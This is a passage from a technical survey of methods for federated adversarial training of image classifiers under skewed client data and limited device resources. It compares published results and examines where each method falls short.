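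However, the smoothing takes Q times as much computation. A client that uses ten-step PGD with Q set to 4 would need 44 forward-backward computations per update instead of 11. In tests on SVHN with 40 clients, smoothing gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. Stronger attacks and greater skew widened the gap. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good model, since a model can do equally badly on both sets. For very unlike data, the paper also recommends SFAT, a change to the server's averaging.

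### Correcting for label skew on the client

*CalFAT*, by Chen and colleagues, deals with label skew alone. It assumes that clients have different shares of each class, but that a cat on one client looks like a cat on any other. In symbols, the class frequencies p_i(y) differ between clients and the distribution of images within a class, p(x | y), does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x on client i belongs to class y is

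$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_l p(x \mid l)\,p_i(l)}$$

Ordinary cross-entropy training fits each client's model to p_i(y | x). Because the class frequencies p_i(y) differ between clients, p_i(y | x) does too, and clients would learn different models even with unlimited data. To avoid this, the network can learn only p(x | y), which all clients share, with the class frequencies supplied separately.

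A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the network's logit f^y(x) stands for the logarithm of p(x | y), up to a constant that is the same for every class, then Bayes' rule becomes

$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f^y(x) + \log \pi_i^y\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(f^l(x) + \log \pi_i^l\right)}$$

where π_i^y is the share of client i's examples that belong to class y, plus a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This is a softmax over adjusted logits. The client adds the logarithm of its class frequencies to the logits, computes cross-entropy as usual, and trains on that. The global model leaves out the adjustment when it classifies new images, which amounts to treating all classes as equally common.

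If a client's images are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and the model gives both classes equal logits, each image has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, under plain cross-entropy. With the adjustment, the probabilities become 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, so the loss on a dog rises to −ln 0.1, or 2.30, and the loss on a cat falls to −ln 0.9, or 0.11. For each image, the pull towards its correct class is 1 minus the probability the model gives that class. The last two columns show this pull multiplied by the class's share of the images.

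| Loss | Loss on a cat | Loss on a dog | Total pull towards "cat" | Total pull towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Calibrated | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Plain training pulls this model towards predicting "cat" before it has learned anything about what cats look like. With calibration, the pulls cancel out, leaving only the information in the images. Chen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the variance between clients' weights tends to zero with calibration as data accumulate, whereas with plain cross-entropy it tends to a positive constant.

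*CalFAT* also uses the adjusted logits in its attack, where PGD searches for the image whose adjusted prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image. This change matters less than the calibrated loss. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training with the calibrated loss reached 63.91% clean accuracy and 30.72% under PGD-20, and the full method reached 64.69% and 31.12%.

The main experiments used five clients and a Dirichlet split, which draws each client's share of every class at random. A parameter β controls the skew. It was set to 0.1, so one or two clients hold most of each class.

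| Dataset | Clean, plain | Clean, CalFAT | PGD-20, plain | PGD-20, CalFAT | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96% | 64.69% | 26.74% | 31.12% | 22.47% | 22.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.96% | 44.57% | 14.67% | 15.21% | 10.87% | 11.49% |
| SVHN | 19.55% | 84.15% | 19.52% | 41.68% | 13.64% | 32.57% |
| ImageNet subset | 30.87% | 49.89% | 18.40% | 19.97% | 11.34% | 12.30% |

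On CIFAR-10, *CalFAT* raises robustness by 4.4 points under PGD-20 but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, and it raises clean accuracy by nearly 18 points. It therefore mainly helps by recovering clean accuracy without losing robustness.

SVHN looks like an exception because plain training failed there. Plain training's 19.55% accuracy is about what a model would get by always predicting "1", the most common digit. A stronger baseline, which gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, had 58.41% clean accuracy and 31.63% under AutoAttack. *CalFAT* beat that baseline by 26 points on clean accuracy and by less than one point under AutoAttack.

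*CalFAT*'s gains in clean accuracy persisted under harder conditions. It kept 61.00% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with β at 0.05. With 100 clients, it reached 41.23%, compared with 23.86% for plain training. It also helped rare classes. When clients trained for one epoch from the same well-trained model, the boundary-weighting baseline left some clients with 0% accuracy on some rare classes, and *CalFAT* had higher average accuracy on most classes.

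The method needs no extra messages, because each client counts its own classes and keeps the counts to itself. It also needs no memory of earlier rounds, so a phone that takes part in only one round can use it. If a client's classes are equally common, the adjustment adds the same number to every logit and has no effect.

That last property is also the method's main limitation. Suppose two clients each have half cat photos and half dog photos, but one client's photos were taken in dim light. The adjustment has no effect on either client, although their data differ greatly. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of difference, called feature skew, to future work. The method also can't supply classes that a client lacks. If a phone has only cat photos, its calibrated loss is close to zero from the start, so it does little harm to the shared model but also contributes very little. If every client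 had only one class, the shared model would have almost nothing to learn from.

### Changing the weights in the average

Slack federated adversarial training, or SFAT, works on the server. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a high adversarial loss marks a client whose attacks have made its bias worse, so the server should rely on that client slightly less:

1. Each client trains adversarially and returns its model with its average loss on adversarial examples.
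2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of all the data, and ranks the clients by the result.
3. It multiplies the averaging weights of the lowest-ranked clients by (1 + α)/(1 − α), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

With α = 1/11, the multiplier is 1.2. If five clients have equal amounts of data and the server favours one, that client gets a weight of 1.2/5.2, or 0.231, and the others get 0.192 each. Plain averaging would give each client 0.2.

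The table compares SFAT with plain averaging on non-IID data. It also includes FedProx and Scaffold, two methods for limiting drift. Scaffold corrects each local step for the usual difference between the client's update direction and the federation's.

| Dataset | Federated method | Clean, plain | Clean, SFAT | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, SFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 58.13% | 63.36% | 29.17% | 31.66% |
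| CIFAR-10 | FedProx | 59.95% | 62.04% | 30.11% | 31.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaffold | 61.44% | 63.16% | 31.03% | 33.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 34.63% | 35.65% | 12.23% | 12.45% |
| SVHN | FedAvg | 91.52% | 91.26% | 66.59% | 68.89% |

For FedAvg on CIFAR-10, α was 1/6, which gives weights of 0.259 and 0.185. Robust accuracy rose by 2.5 points, and the standard deviation between SFAT runs was 0.7 points. The gain on CIFAR-100 is too small to matter. These models can't be compared directly with the *CalFAT* ones, because the data splits differ.

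Scaffold alone improved on FedAvg by three-quarters as much as SFAT did, and combining the two worked best. But in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Scaffold lowered the clean accuracy of PGD training on non-IID data from 46.84% to 42.44% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Scaffold also stores a correction on each client between rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

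SFAT seems to help for a reason specific to adversarial training. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same weighting to ordinary federated training, clean accuracy fell. In adversarial training, clients' models were closer to their average in later rounds under SFAT than under plain averaging. SFAT also raised accuracy under PGD-20 by between 1.4 and 3 points in tests with 10, 20, 25 and 50 clients.

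They also reversed the weighting, so that clients with high adversarial loss counted for more, which is the obvious way to protect badly served clients. In these experiments, it made the shared model less robust than plain averaging did. So did agnostic federated learning, an existing fairness method that also gives more weight to clients with high loss.

### Whether SFAT neglects hard clients

A clinic with an old scanner may have a higher loss than the others in every round, and SFAT would then discount it every time. Zhu and colleagues tracked which client SFAT favoured in one experiment and found that it changed over time, but their split gave every client the same degree of skew, so no client had a lasting disadvantage of this kind. To show that SFAT doesn't hurt clients with harder data, an experiment would have to include such clients and report accuracy for each client.

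A client that SFAT never favours loses little direct influence. In the five-client example, its weight is 0.192 instead of 0.2, a cut of 4%. At α = 1/6, the cut is about 7%.

A more serious problem is that low adversarial loss doesn't always mean low bias. A client whose data contains only cats can bring its loss close to zero by always predicting "cat", because no attack can change a constant answer. The ranking would then favour the most biased client, although it is meant to favour the least biased. Experiments with equally skewed clients cannot reveal this.

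Unequal data sizes can also distort the ranking, since the server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data. A client with 100 examples and a loss of 2.0 scores 200 (before dividing by the total), and one with 1,000 examples and a loss of 0.5 scores 500. The server would favour the small client although its loss is four times as high. The version that Ding and colleagues analyse avoids this by ranking clients by average loss.

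Their theory gives SFAT a modest benefit. It divides two terms in the limit on the generalisation gap by

$$r_\alpha = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat m}{m}$$

where m̂ of the m clients are favoured. With α = 1/11 and one client in five favoured, r is 1.04, so these terms shrink by about 4%.

Ding and colleagues also give a formula for setting α automatically, as 1 minus the ratio of the favoured clients' total loss to the other clients' total loss. The formula needs care because it can produce a large α. If five clients have identical losses and the server favours one, α is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, and the favoured client gets 64% of the weight. Zhu and colleagues found clear benefits only for α up to about 1/6, and warned that larger values could reduce clean accuracy. They suggest starting with a very small α and raising it gradually.

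Ding and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, weighting each client by the distance between its clean and adversarial data. As written, this gives more influence to the clients whose data change most under attack, which seems to work against SFAT.

SFAT requires every client to reveal one number per round, its adversarial loss. The server doesn't have to see individual models, because it could collect the losses first and send each client its weight, and the clients could scale their updates before secure aggregation adds them up. A dishonest client could report a falsely low loss to gain influence, but the multiplier limits its weight to 1.2 or 1.4 times that of an equally large client that the server doesn't favour.

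### Guiding local training with the global model

*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* proposes a method called DBFAT, which changes local training in two ways and leaves averaging alone. The first is to give more weight to examples near the decision boundary. The client counts how many PGD steps, d, it takes to make the model misclassify each image, and sets the weight of image i in a batch to

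$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

In a batch of four images that take 1, 2, 5 and 8 steps, the weights are 0.94, 0.88, 0.69 and 0.50. The weights are almost equal in larger batches. If 64 images take five steps on average, the steps sum to 320, so an image that takes one step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that takes ten gets 0.969.

The second change uses the global model as a guide. Averaging tends to cancel out clients' individual biases, so the global model should have a better boundary for clean images than any local one. The local loss is

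$$\rho\cdot \mathrm{CE}\left(f^{loc}(x^{adv}), y\right) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(f^{loc}(x^{adv})\,\|\,f^{glo}(x)\right)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The second term pulls the local model's prediction on an adversarial image towards the global model's prediction on the clean original. The constant β, which is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter, sets the strength of this pull. The method adds one forward pass per clean image but no communication, because each client already has a copy of the global model from the start of the round.

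These are the CIFAR-10 results with 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. AVMixup is the strongest of the other defences on non-IID data.

| Method | Clean, IID | AutoAttack, IID | Clean, non-IID | AutoAttack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 58.75% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 8.63% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 22.25% | 48.23% | 19.43% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 21.20% |

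On non-IID data, DBFAT is 12.6 points more robust than plain training, mostly because plain training nearly collapsed. Its lead over AVMixup is 1.8 points. The experiment is still useful because each client trains in only one round out of ten on average, which is closer to a phone network than the five-client tests are.

Removing the boundary weights lowered clean accuracy from 52.16% to 48.44% and average robust accuracy over four attacks from 27.80% to 25.89%. Removing the global guide lowered each by about one percentage point. Boundary weights as nearly equal as 0.997 and 0.969 seem unlikely to have such a large effect, so the code may scale them differently from the published formula, or the batches may be small.

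The strength of the guide, β, needs careful tuning. On MNIST, average robust accuracy was 53.22% with β at 1.5, but 34.24% at 2 and 26.64% at 4. On Fashion-MNIST, the preferred value was 2. As with FedCurv's penalty, the right setting would be hard to find in a federation with few client visits available for tuning.

The global model's predictions, which guide the local model, can also be wrong. They are poor in early rounds, and they may stay poor on dim photographs if such photographs are rare in the federation. The local model would then learn the global model's mistakes.

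### Sharing examples between clients

Other remedies give clients examples from outside their own data. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proposed EFAT, in which clients exchange adversarial examples, in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*. The method needs a labelled public dataset. The server trains an initial model on it and gives each client part of it. In each round, the client uses its own model to attack its public images and sends the resulting adversarial images to the other clients. It then trains on its private data, its own adversarial images and those it has received.

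Each client therefore trains against the weaknesses of several models. Its private images never leave the device, and the published loss uses only clean versions of them, so all the adversarial training happens on public images. If the public data contain no dim photographs, no client learns to resist attacks on them.

Luo and colleagues tested feature skew with five collections of digits in different styles, including MNIST and SVHN. They trained on four collections and assigned the fifth to the attacker. The attacks were black-box, meaning the attacker did not use the defended model's weights. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD.

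| Attacker's digits | Baseline | EFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits | 61.78% | 85.84% |
| USPS (scanned post codes) | 78.06% | 83.45% |
| MNIST-M (MNIST on photographic backgrounds) | 58.61% | 71.65% |
| SVHN | 27.15% | 45.50% |
| MNIST | 90.05% | 98.65% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 24 points. Some of that gain may come from the public data, which cover all styles or classes evenly and would help even without an exchange of attacks. Variants of the method did slightly better than EFAT against MNIST-M and SVHN.

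The larger limitation is that Luo and colleagues set white-box attacks aside. They do so because an attacker normally doesn't know the model's parameters, but in federated learning any client may know them.

Exchanging adversarial images also reveals information about each client's model. Anyone with the public original can subtract it from the adversarial version to recover the perturbation, which reflects the gradients of the client's model. Other clients therefore repeatedly receive information about a model that secure aggregation would hide even from the server. They also receive working attacks on a model very similar to the federation's shared model. Applying the same scheme to private images would be far worse, because an image changed by 8/255 still shows its original content.

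A simpler option is to share ordinary images. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* used a common pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 1,000 per class. Each client made adversarial and noisy versions of its own images and its share of the pool, then trained on those. The results below are for five clients, two classes per client and 50 rounds.

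| Share of the common pool | Common images per client | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first 1,000 shared images brought most of the improvement. If the five clients divided the remaining 40,000 images equally, each had 8,000 of its own, so the shared images made up only a ninth of its training data. As more images were shared, robustness rose slowly and unevenly, and the dip at 80% suggests that runs can differ by several points. Sharing also helped the one-class federation, where putting half the pool on every client raised clean accuracy from 10.97% to 67.42%.

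The robust accuracy figures are weak evidence, though, because they were measured only under FGSM and the researchers added random noise to the test images, which partly disrupts the perturbation. The noise had a standard deviation about three times the attack's bound. In their centralised tests, adding noise to both training and test images raised accuracy under FGSM from 47.05% to 55.95%.

The same problem affects their claim to have beaten *CalFAT*. They report 68.52% clean accuracy, against 64.69% for *CalFAT*. Their accuracy under FGSM is 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in the table, against 35.02% for *CalFAT*. The last figure almost matches the one Chen and colleagues published, apparently without the noise. The clean comparison is more informative, but it still compares a method that shares data with one that doesn't.

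The study compared ReLU, the usual activation function (the simple nonlinear function between a network's layers), with ten alternatives, but only in centralised training. None of them beat ReLU on both clean and robust accuracy in the main tests, so every federated run used ReLU. It is still unknown whether another function would work better when clients' data differ.

### Matching the remedy to the difference

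The remedies differ in what they correct and in what clients must share. Small groups of clients that can exchange larger messages or follow a schedule of local epochs can also use FedCurv and FedDynAT, which limit drift in general.

| Remedy | Suited to | What clients reveal besides their model updates | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT | Label skew | Nothing | Class counts, kept on the client |
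| SFAT | Clients with similar degrees of skew | One adversarial loss per round | Individual weights for clients |
| DBFAT | Label skew in tests; feature skew in principle | Nothing | A forward pass through the global model, and tuning of β |
| EFAT | Label or feature skew, against black-box attacks | Adversarial public images, which reflect the client's model | Labelled public data and traffic between clients |
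| Common pool of images | Severe label skew | Every private image put into the pool | Public images, or clients willing to give some up |

*CalFAT* is a sensible first choice for label skew. It takes almost no extra computation, has no effect when classes are balanced, and reveals nothing new about clients' data. If many clients have only one class, even a small common pool of public images is likely to help more, provided that images resembling the clients' own are available.

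CalFAT and SFAT change different parts of training, so a federation could use both, but CalFAT's loss would affect which clients SFAT favours. At equal logits, the client with 90% cats has an average calibrated loss of 0.33, while a client with equal numbers of cats and dogs has 0.69. SFAT would then favour the first client before either had learned anything. A server that combines the two methods should have clients report a loss that gives each class equal weight, and leave out clients with too few classes to measure it. This adjustment is untested.

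The evidence on feature skew is much weaker. EFAT's digit experiment covers only black-box attacks, and DBFAT's published tests mostly cover label skew. The most encouraging result comes from Jia and colleagues' brain-signal system, in which batch normalisation raised both clean and robust accuracy. Normalisation layers can also transfer robustness from one client to another, which helps when some devices lack the computing power to generate adversarial examples.

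## When only some clients can train adversarially

Many devices can't run the training described so far, because PGD takes too much computation or the network doesn't fit in their memory. If the weak devices train only on clean images, the shortage of adversarial passes gets worse.

If a fifth of clients can train adversarially and all clients hold equal amounts of data, the expected number of adversarial passes, averaged over all examples, falls to a fifth. In the FE-MNIST run by Zizzo and colleagues, that would mean about 0.3 passes per image instead of 1.6. Images on the clients that can train adversarially would still get 1.6 adversarial passes, and all other images would get none. Running five times as many rounds would restore the average, but only by giving the images on those same clients eight passes each.

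The images left out of adversarial training are unlikely to be a random sample. Cheap phones tend to have worse cameras and slower processors, so a federation's dim or blurry photographs may be mostly on devices that never train adversarially.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FADE*, measured the loss with 100 clients and label skew. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Clients training adversarially | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
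|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.39% | 66.93% | 64.73% | 33.27% |
| A fifth | 83.83% | 48.61% | 74.77% | 19.22% |

A fifth of the clients still produced more than half of the robustness, and clean accuracy rose.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much further, from 57.28% to 16.51%, when each client kept its own normalisation layers and was tested on images with its own mix of classes. Clients that cannot train adversarially apparently gain little from those that can unless robustness is also passed to their normalisation layers.

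### Sharing robustness through normalisation statistics

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, propose a method called FedRBN that does this. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a network:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\nu}} + b$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance that the layer has estimated from its data, w and b are learned, and ν is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adversarial images shift the mean and variance inside the network even when the change to the pixels is almost invisible. A network can therefore do better with one set of statistics for clean inputs and another for adversarial ones. If clients' images also look different, each client needs its own two sets, but a weak client has no adversarial images from which to estimate the second. FedRBN supplies an estimate:

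1. A strong client trains on clean images using its clean statistics and on PGD images using its adversarial statistics, with equal weight on the two losses. It returns its weights and both sets of statistics.
2. A weak client trains only on clean images and returns its weights and clean statistics.
3. The server averages the weights. It then compares each weak client's clean statistics with those of every strong client, using cosine similarity averaged over the layers.
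4. It gives the weak client a weighted average of the strong clients' adversarial statistics. If $s_j$ is the similarity to strong client j, the weights are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/0.01)}{\sum_i \exp(s_i/0.01)}$$

Dividing the similarities by 0.01 amplifies small differences between them. With two strong clients at similarities of 0.99 and 0.97, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the weak client borrows mostly from the more similar one.

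The weak client also adds a term to its loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x;\text{clean}),y\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x;\text{borrowed}),y\right)$$

Both terms use clean images. The second term passes them through the borrowed statistics, which stay frozen, so that the shared weights learn to work with those statistics on this client's data. The default λ is 0.5.

Hong and colleagues tested feature skew on two datasets. Digits has 50 clients, ten for each of five styles, and DomainNet has 30 clients with photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of image. The table gives robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. In the third column, the only strong clients are the ten with MNIST digits.

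| Method | Digits, all strong | Digits, a fifth of each style | Digits, MNIST clients only | DomainNet, all strong | DomainNet, a fifth of each style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.3% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 24.6% | 15.4% |
| Own normalisation layers | 60.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 35.2% | 20.3% |
| FedRBN | 62.0% | 55.8% | 58.5% | 35.7% | 28.1% |

When a fifth of clients trained adversarially, FedRBN lost about six points on Digits, while the other two methods lost 16 and 19. FedRBN also stayed ahead under AutoAttack on Digits, scoring 48.3% compared with 32.9% for FedAvg.

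FedRBN's results depended on the extra loss term as well as the borrowed statistics. Without the term, FedRBN reached 51.0% on Digits. On DomainNet it reached 21.4%, slightly less than the 22.1% the same model scored with each client's clean statistics. Adding the term raised the DomainNet figure to 28.1%. When the styles differ greatly, borrowed statistics seem useless until the weights have adapted to them.

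How well robustness spreads also depends on which clients are strong. In a smaller experiment with one client per style, robustness spread least well when the strong client held MNIST digits and better when it held SVHN or synthetic ones.

Hong and colleagues say FedRBN needs less than 33% of the computation of full adversarial training. By their own counts, the figure is about 39% on Digits and 40% on DomainNet at the default λ. The extra term roughly doubles a weak client's work, to two forward-backward computations per update. Single-step adversarial training also takes two, so a device that can run the default version of FedRBN could probably generate its own adversarial examples. The published benchmark doesn't compare these two options, which seems the most important comparison to make.

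FedRBN suits hospitals better than phones because the published algorithm has every client take part in every round. The server also needs each client's statistics separately to measure similarity, and a phone joining for the first time has none to compare. Sharing separate statistics could leak information about a client's data, so Hong and colleagues suggest adding noise to them.

### Why other papers find FedRBN weaker

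Later papers tested FedRBN under label skew, which its developers had not done. In the *FADE* experiments, when a fifth of the clients were strong, it reached 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.28% when all clients trained adversarially. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, at 62.14% against 82.92%. Tang and colleagues conclude that FedRBN cannot maintain robustness, which seems harsh for CIFAR-10. The version they describe also differs from the original, with another formula for the borrowed statistics and no extra loss term. However, they gave FedRBN an advantage by assuming a perfect detector that chose the right statistics for each test image.

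FedRBN did less well in the *FedProphet* experiments by Tang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 42.88%, against 56.76% for full adversarial training. On Caltech-256, its clean accuracy was 78.38%, but its robust accuracy was 3.14% under 20-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

Hossain, Fime and Imteaj (2026), in *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt*, compared FedRBN with plain federated adversarial training under severe label skew (a Dirichlet β of 0.05). On CIFAR-10, FedRBN had lower clean accuracy (39.35% against 47.13%) and lower accuracy under AutoAttack (19.47% against 21.28%). On SVHN, its accuracy under AutoAttack was twice that of plain adversarial training, but plain adversarial training had collapsed there, with a clean accuracy of only 18.7%.

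These results can all be right. Under feature skew, similar statistics suggest that two clients have images in a similar style. Under label skew, they may only mean that the clients hold the same classes, and the borrowed statistics then carry little information about the other classes. Classifying Caltech-256 images is also much harder than reading digits. No experiment varies the kind of skew while keeping the dataset and the version of FedRBN fixed, so the explanation remains a guess.

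### Weighting strong clients more heavily

SFAT, the server weighting that favours clients with low adversarial loss, doesn't cover clients that train only on clean images, because they have no adversarial loss to report. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends SFAT to federations that include both kinds of client. The extended version, SFAT\*, uses hierarchical aggregation, in which a server combines models in stages instead of all at once.

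Staged averaging can give a group of clients a weight that doesn't depend on the group's size. Suppose one of five clients of equal size trains adversarially. Plain averaging gives its model a fifth of the weight. If the server first averaged the four clean-trained models, then averaged the result equally with the adversarially trained model, that model would get half. This should make the global model more robust, but one client's data would then have half the influence on it. If the clients that train adversarially have unusual data, the federation would have to decide how much of the resulting bias to accept.

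### One strong client and a fifth of the data

Hossain and colleagues make the strongest claim about weak devices. They report that their method, FAML, needs only one adversarially trained client and 20% of the training data. FAML uses meta-learning. In an inner update, a client adapts a copy of the model to its data. In an outer update, it evaluates the adapted copy and changes the starting weights to make that adaptation work better. FAML applies its robust loss only in the outer update, which saves computation and was sufficient in their tests.

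Two penalties keep each client's predictions close to the global model's, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. A mask adjusts the penalties according to how confident and how correct the global model is. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 37.50% without the penalties, 35.15% with both penalties but no mask, and 43.20% with both penalties and the mask. Guiding clients with the global model can therefore do harm when that model is wrong, which is also a risk for DBFAT.

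The data split for CIFAR-10 has five clients, so one strong client would be a fifth of the federation, the same share as in the main FedRBN tests. Further tests used 10, 20 and 50 clients. The attacks were FGSM, 20-step PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. These are the results at β = 0.05, with CalFAT trained on all the data:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | AutoAttack |
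|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CalFAT | 61.00% | 32.40% | 29.75% | 29.50% | 25.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | FAML | 62.25% | 37.37% | 44.95% | 35.27% | 26.52% |
| SVHN | CalFAT | 77.50% | 46.50% | 40.20% | 40.00% | 31.40% |
| SVHN | FAML | 81.00% | 52.00% | 63.00% | 44.90% | 40.00% |

FAML does better under BIM than under FGSM, although BIM should be the stronger attack. The BIM tests are probably flawed, since PGD, a very similar attack, lowers accuracy as expected. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 22.81 points, which is almost exactly FAML's lead under BIM on SVHN. AutoAttack is a better guide, and under it FAML leads by nearly nine points on SVHN and by less than one on CIFAR-10.

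Matching CalFAT with a fifth of the data is still impressive, but it doesn't show that FAML works with few passes. The published training curves run for 100 to 150 rounds, so if every client joined every round, each would have gone through its small dataset about 100 times. With one strong client, the result also depends on which client that is, and testing each client in that role would show how much.

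### Training the network one module at a time

*FADE* and *FedProphet* shrink adversarial training so that weak devices can do it, instead of excusing them from it. Training needs memory for weights, gradients and the outputs of every layer. In the *FedProphet* experiments, the CIFAR-10 network needed 302 MB and the Caltech-256 network 1,130 MB. A device with less memory can keep part of the network in slower storage and swap it in when needed, but it must do this for every forward and backward pass, and PGD adds many of these. A smaller network avoids swapping but is less accurate. On Caltech-256, using a network that needed a fifth of the memory lowered clean accuracy from 46.56% to 25.64% and robust accuracy from 19.76% to 13.49%.

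FedProphet and FADE both cut the network into modules of one or more consecutive layers. A small temporary classifier attached to each module's output supplies a loss, so a device can train the module without loading the later layers. FedProphet freezes each module before starting the next. In FADE, each client picks a module at random in every round, and clients can cut the network in different places.

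#### From robust modules to a robust network

A module can resist attacks according to its own temporary classifier while the complete network fails. The argument that connects the two follows a perturbation through the network. Let $z_m$ be the output of module m, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the bound on changes to the image. Suppose that for every module before the last,

$$\max_{\|\delta_{m-1}\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}} \|\Delta z_m\| \le \varepsilon_m$$

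In words, if the module's input changes by at most $\varepsilon_{m-1}$, its output changes by at most $\varepsilon_m$. In a network of three modules, a change of at most $\varepsilon_0$ to the image moves the first module's output by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the second's by at most $\varepsilon_2$. If the last module's loss rises by at most $c$ when its input changes by at most $\varepsilon_2$, then no allowed change to the image can raise the network's loss by more than $c$.

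Adversarial training limits how much the loss rises, but this argument needs a limit on how far the outputs move. The two are linked if the temporary classifier's loss is strongly convex in $z_m$, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a bowl of steepness μ in every direction. (This μ is unrelated to the mean in batch normalisation.) Moving the output by Δz then raises the loss by at least

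$$g^{\top}\Delta z + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\Delta z\|^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss at $z_m$. If adversarial training keeps the rise below c, completing the square gives

$$\|\Delta z\| \le \frac{\|g\|}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu}+\frac{\|g\|^2}{\mu^2}}$$

With μ = 1, a gradient of size 0.1 and c = 0.5, the output can move by at most about 1.1. Lowering c to 0.125 reduces this limit to about 0.6.

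Tang and colleagues assumed in *FADE* that a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss is strongly convex. *FedProphet* points out that this need not hold, because the output z can move any distance in a direction the classifier ignores without changing the loss. FedProphet therefore adds (μ/2)‖z‖² to the loss.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The main experiments set μ to 0.00001 because much larger values could make training diverge. With that μ, a gradient of 0.01 and c = 0.1, the formula allows a movement of about 2,000. The server's adjustable bounds on the features are also smaller than the argument requires. The theory explains why training by module can work, but the evidence that it works comes from attacks on the finished network.

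#### Accuracy, memory and time

The *FedProphet* experiments used 100 clients with label skew, with ten clients training in each round. The table gives results for an even mix of devices, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. FedRolex has each client train a changing subset of the network's neurons.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
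|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with swapping | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| FedProphet | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedRolex with adversarial training | 67.14% | 54.13% | 30.18% | 11.78% |

FedProphet nearly matched training the whole network while cutting the memory requirement by 80%. Training was 2.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256. With a larger share of weak devices, it was 1.9 and 7.7 times as fast. Robust accuracy on Caltech-256 in that setting fell to 14.93%, nearly five points below the whole-network result.

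The times include computation and storage access but not communication, and FedProphet can need many more rounds. Training the whole network took 500 rounds, or 192 passes over each CIFAR-10 image. FedProphet allows up to 500 rounds for each of seven modules, which could mean 1,344 passes, although a module stops early if accuracy hasn't improved for 50 rounds. FedProphet lets weak devices take part and brings their images into adversarial training, but each device may have to take many more turns. For phones that join once or twice, that could be a worse problem than leaving weak devices' images out of adversarial training.

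FedProphet also depends on strong devices. The server gives a client extra modules to train if they fit in its memory and it can finish them before the slowest client finishes one. Without this rule, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.79% to 71.66%. On Caltech-256, the harder dataset, clean accuracy fell from 45.04% to 14.67% and robust accuracy from 19.74% to 7.93%, so training the modules separately evidently isn't enough there.

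FADE's results on CIFAR-10 are similar. When a fifth of clients trained the whole network and the rest each trained one of two modules, FADE reached 65.42% clean and 32.22% robust accuracy, close to the 64.73% and 33.27% of full adversarial training. Cutting the weak clients' network into four modules reduced their memory requirement by more than 70%, but robust accuracy fell to 29.33%. Tang and colleagues tested only against ten-step PGD. For future work, they suggest combining module training with faster attacks, which would reduce computation as well as memory.

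### Moving robust training to the server

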